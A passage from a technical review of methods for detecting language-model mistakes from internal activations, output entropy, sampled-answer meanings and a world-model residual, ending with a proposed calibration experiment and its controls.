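Kumaran and colleagues started from a theory of confidence by the neuroscientists Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw, and did not set out to test predictive coding. Daw also co-wrote the new study. If confidence comes from the same signal that selected an answer, the selected answer will always look best, and the system can never conclude that it made a mistake. Fleming and Daw's theory adds a second, partly independent evaluation that can disagree with the choice. For example, a person who can't recall a name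 may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

The second evaluation resembles a prediction error if stored knowledge counts as the prediction and the finished answer as the input. An experiment with wrong answers written by GPT-4o fits this reading. Gemma accepted 31 per cent of plausible wrong answers, 11 per cent of clearly wrong answers on the same topic and 2 per cent of unrelated ones. Its average confidence in the three kinds of answer was 0.31, 0.12 and 0.06 respectively. An error signal that grows with the mismatch between prediction and input would produce this pattern. But the three kinds of answer also use different words, and Gemma could reject an unrelated answer because it has nothing to do with the question, without having predicted any particular answer.

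The signal at least differs from surprise about tokens. Among Gemma's own wrong answers, the probe's score had a correlation of only 0.02 with the answer's token probabilities. This difference matters for confident mistakes. If a model gives *Sydney* a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia, token surprise is very low, but a later evaluation could still detect that *Sydney* doesn't fit *capital of Australia*.

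To show that the signal compares the written answer with an expected one, researchers would have to change the expectation. They could alter what the model retrieves as Australia's capital while leaving the written answer, *Sydney*, unchanged. If the signal is a prediction error, it should shrink when the retrieved capital becomes Sydney and grow when it becomes Perth. They could also check whether they can decode both the expected and written answers from the activations, since an error vector should depend on both. Until someone runs these tests, it is safer to call the signal an evaluation of the answer by an unknown mechanism.

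### Comparing the places to look

Researchers can look for uncertainty in the updates that individual components write to the residual stream, in the residual stream itself, in the token probabilities, or in the meanings of several sampled answers. The updates add up to the residual stream, which determines the token probabilities, which determine how likely each meaning is. Earlier stages therefore contain at least as much information as later ones, although a probe may not be able to find it.

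To measure how much the earlier stages add, Liang and colleagues first trained a probe on features of 20 sampled answers and their meanings, then added features from the token probabilities, the residual stream and the component updates, one at a time. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answer was correct.

| Features available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
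|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus residual stream | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The gains were even smaller for the other two models, at most 0.02 from the first row to the last. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so sampled answers can't differ in wording and the other features can add little. Each row includes the features above it, so the table doesn't show how well the residual stream would do alone. But reading the residual stream takes one run of the model, while comparing meanings requires generating 20 more answers.

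The residual stream helped only a little on average, but it helped most when the model was confident and wrong, which is when output probabilities are least useful for detecting a mistake. However, every kind of feature became less accurate as the model's confidence rose.

Liang and colleagues also tested an established uncertainty measure at each stage, and none did better than the corresponding probe. Entropy over meanings did almost as well as its probe. A method that compares the activations of different sampled answers did no better than chance on MMLU, where the samples were nearly identical.

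A probe can also predict mistakes from the difficulty of the task, before the model has produced an answer. In *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 2B summarised long texts, and another model scored how far each summary departed from its source. Sparse autoencoder features from the prompt alone predicted these scores. Such a signal can predict mistakes well without involving any comparison between an answer and an expectation.

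Kumaran and colleagues partly addressed this problem. They estimated Gemma's knowledge of each answer by sampling 20 responses, and the line-break probe still helped predict whether Gemma would change its answer and whether the second answer would be right. They also found that the direction for the verdict was almost perpendicular to a direction for Gemma's knowledge of the answer. This is weaker evidence of independence, because readings along perpendicular directions can still be correlated.

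### Probes on new data

A mistake detector is most useful on questions unlike those used to train it. When Yang and colleagues trained their entropy classifier on one benchmark and tested it on another, the AUROC averaged 0.848, compared with about 0.91 in their main tests. A classifier trained directly on the activations averaged 0.678 on new benchmarks. A short list of entropies may transfer better because it leaves out most of the information about topic and wording, which can be spuriously correlated with correctness.

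Kumaran and colleagues also trained the verdict probe on a task in which Gemma decides how two sentences are logically related. The probe transferred well in only one direction.

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.986 | 0.587 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.934 | 0.868 |

The probe trained on sentence pairs must have picked up something the two tasks share. The trivia probe probably relied more on features specific to trivia, which helped little elsewhere. Neither probe did much better than chance on the other task at predicting whether a corrected answer would be right.

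The results for computer code are less encouraging. In earlier work, Ribeiro and others used a direction for correctness to pick the right program from four candidates. This worked in at best 41 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. One explanation was that right and wrong programs also differed in style and structure, which made the direction less specific to correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore made pairs of programs that differed only in a small bug, such as a plus sign changed to a minus.

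On one benchmark, a direction was fitted to pairs of working and broken programs that differed by a small artificial edit. It separated the pairs very accurately but did not help choose among ordinary candidate programs. The direction may have captured signs of the edit itself, which are absent when a model writes a whole program that doesn't work. A controlled set of examples can remove one confound but introduce another, so a probe also needs testing on naturally occurring mistakes.

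### A residual that flags mistakes in a world model

Outside language, a residual can predict a model's mistakes quite well. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied a world model, a network that predicts the next video frame from earlier frames and an action. They trained it on 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games. The network compresses each frame into a code and predicts the next code, ẑ. The residual is

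|ẑ − encode(decode(ẑ))|

The network computes it by turning the predicted code into an image and then back into a code. If the prediction resembles the training frames, the new code should be almost the same as the original. If the prediction is strange, such as a maze with impossible walls, the new code should be different.

Across 9,000 video sequences, this residual had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the predictions. Hansen and Wang also used it to identify failures in which the model ignored the action or predicted the future less accurately than repeating the last frame would. They divided the residual by the typical amount of motion, because busy scenes are harder to predict.

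| Signal | AUROC for ignoring the action | AUROC for doing worse than a repeated frame |
|---|---|---|
| Residual divided by motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Disagreement between repeated predictions, divided by motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The residual is clearly better than motion at detecting ignored actions, but slightly worse at detecting the second kind of failure. A residual can therefore have a high AUROC without adding predictive value to a simple measure of difficulty.

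This signal measures whether the prediction is consistent with what the network has learned. It doesn't use the next real frame, so it is available before the outcome and is also not a prediction error in the predictive coding sense. The closest parallel in a language model is Gemma taking its own answer back in as input and checking whether it fits.

### The missing head-to-head test

None of the comparisons above measures the calibration of both an internal prediction-error signal and entropy against the correctness of the model's own answers. *TriLens* compares surprise, entropy and a mismatch between layers, but mostly on supplied answers and with ranking measures. Kumaran and colleagues measured calibration on Gemma's own answers, but only for stated confidence and token probabilities. G. and Lindsey separated surprise from entropy inside the model but did not score any answers.

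One experiment could combine these parts. A model would answer several thousand questions whose answers can be checked, both by always choosing the most likely token and by sampling. Researchers would record its activations during each answer and at the line break after it, then compare the following signals.

| Signal | Role in the test |
|---|---|
| Surprise direction at the answer's tokens | Candidate error signal |
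| The same signal minus decoded entropy | Candidate precision-weighted error |
| Evaluation at the line break | Candidate error about the whole answer |
| Output entropy and token probabilities | Baseline from the output |
| Entropy at every layer | Baseline for internal uncertainty |
| Entropy over the meanings of 20 samples | Baseline for uncertainty about the answer |
| Stated confidence | Baseline from the model's own report |
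| Probe on the question alone | Baseline for difficulty |
| Word frequency and answer length | Baseline for surface features |

To measure calibration, researchers would first have to convert each signal s into a probability of being right, p, for example with

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

They would fit a and b on one set of questions and measure calibration on others. If the other questions were of the same kind, fitting a and b would make almost any signal look reasonably calibrated, even a useless one. Measuring calibration on an entirely different dataset, with a and b unchanged, would be much more informative.

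A score that rewards both calibration and separation would also help. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average log loss is

−average of [ y log₂ p + (1 − y) log₂(1 − p) ]

A predictor that used only Gemma's overall accuracy of 75.5 per cent would have a loss of about 0.80 bits per answer. The main result would be how much the loss falls when researchers add the error signal to a predictor that already uses all the baselines. For example, if entropy and the other baselines reduce the loss to 0.65 bits and adding the error signal reduces it to 0.60, the signal contributes 0.05 bits.

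The comparison needs several controls, which would also cover most of the earlier tests for an uncertainty signal:

- To remove differences in difficulty, researchers should compare right and wrong sampled answers to the same question.
- To remove differences in wording, they should use the same answer in both roles. *Canberra* is right for the capital of Australia and wrong for its largest city.
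- Because the surprise directions change with the source of the text, they should fit and test the probes on the model's own answers, and then repeat the test on supplied ones.
- They should train separate probes for the model's verdict and for the truth, and report both.
- They should give separate results for narrow ranges of output entropy, especially the lowest.

The last control matters because a confident mistake in the model's own text is no more surprising than an equally confident right answer. An error signal about tokens should therefore do very little to improve detection of confident mistakes, whereas an evaluation of the finished answer might help. The study by Kumaran and colleagues would provide enough cases to test this, because Gemma accepted about 1,200 of its wrong answers.

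A signal that passed all these tests would be a good mistake detector, but it could still be a general evaluation of the answer rather than a difference between the expected and written answers. To find out, researchers would have to change the expected answer inside the model, keep the written answer fixed and see whether the signal changes. They should also remove the signal and check whether the model's stated confidence and verdicts become less accurate while its ability to answer the questions stays the same.
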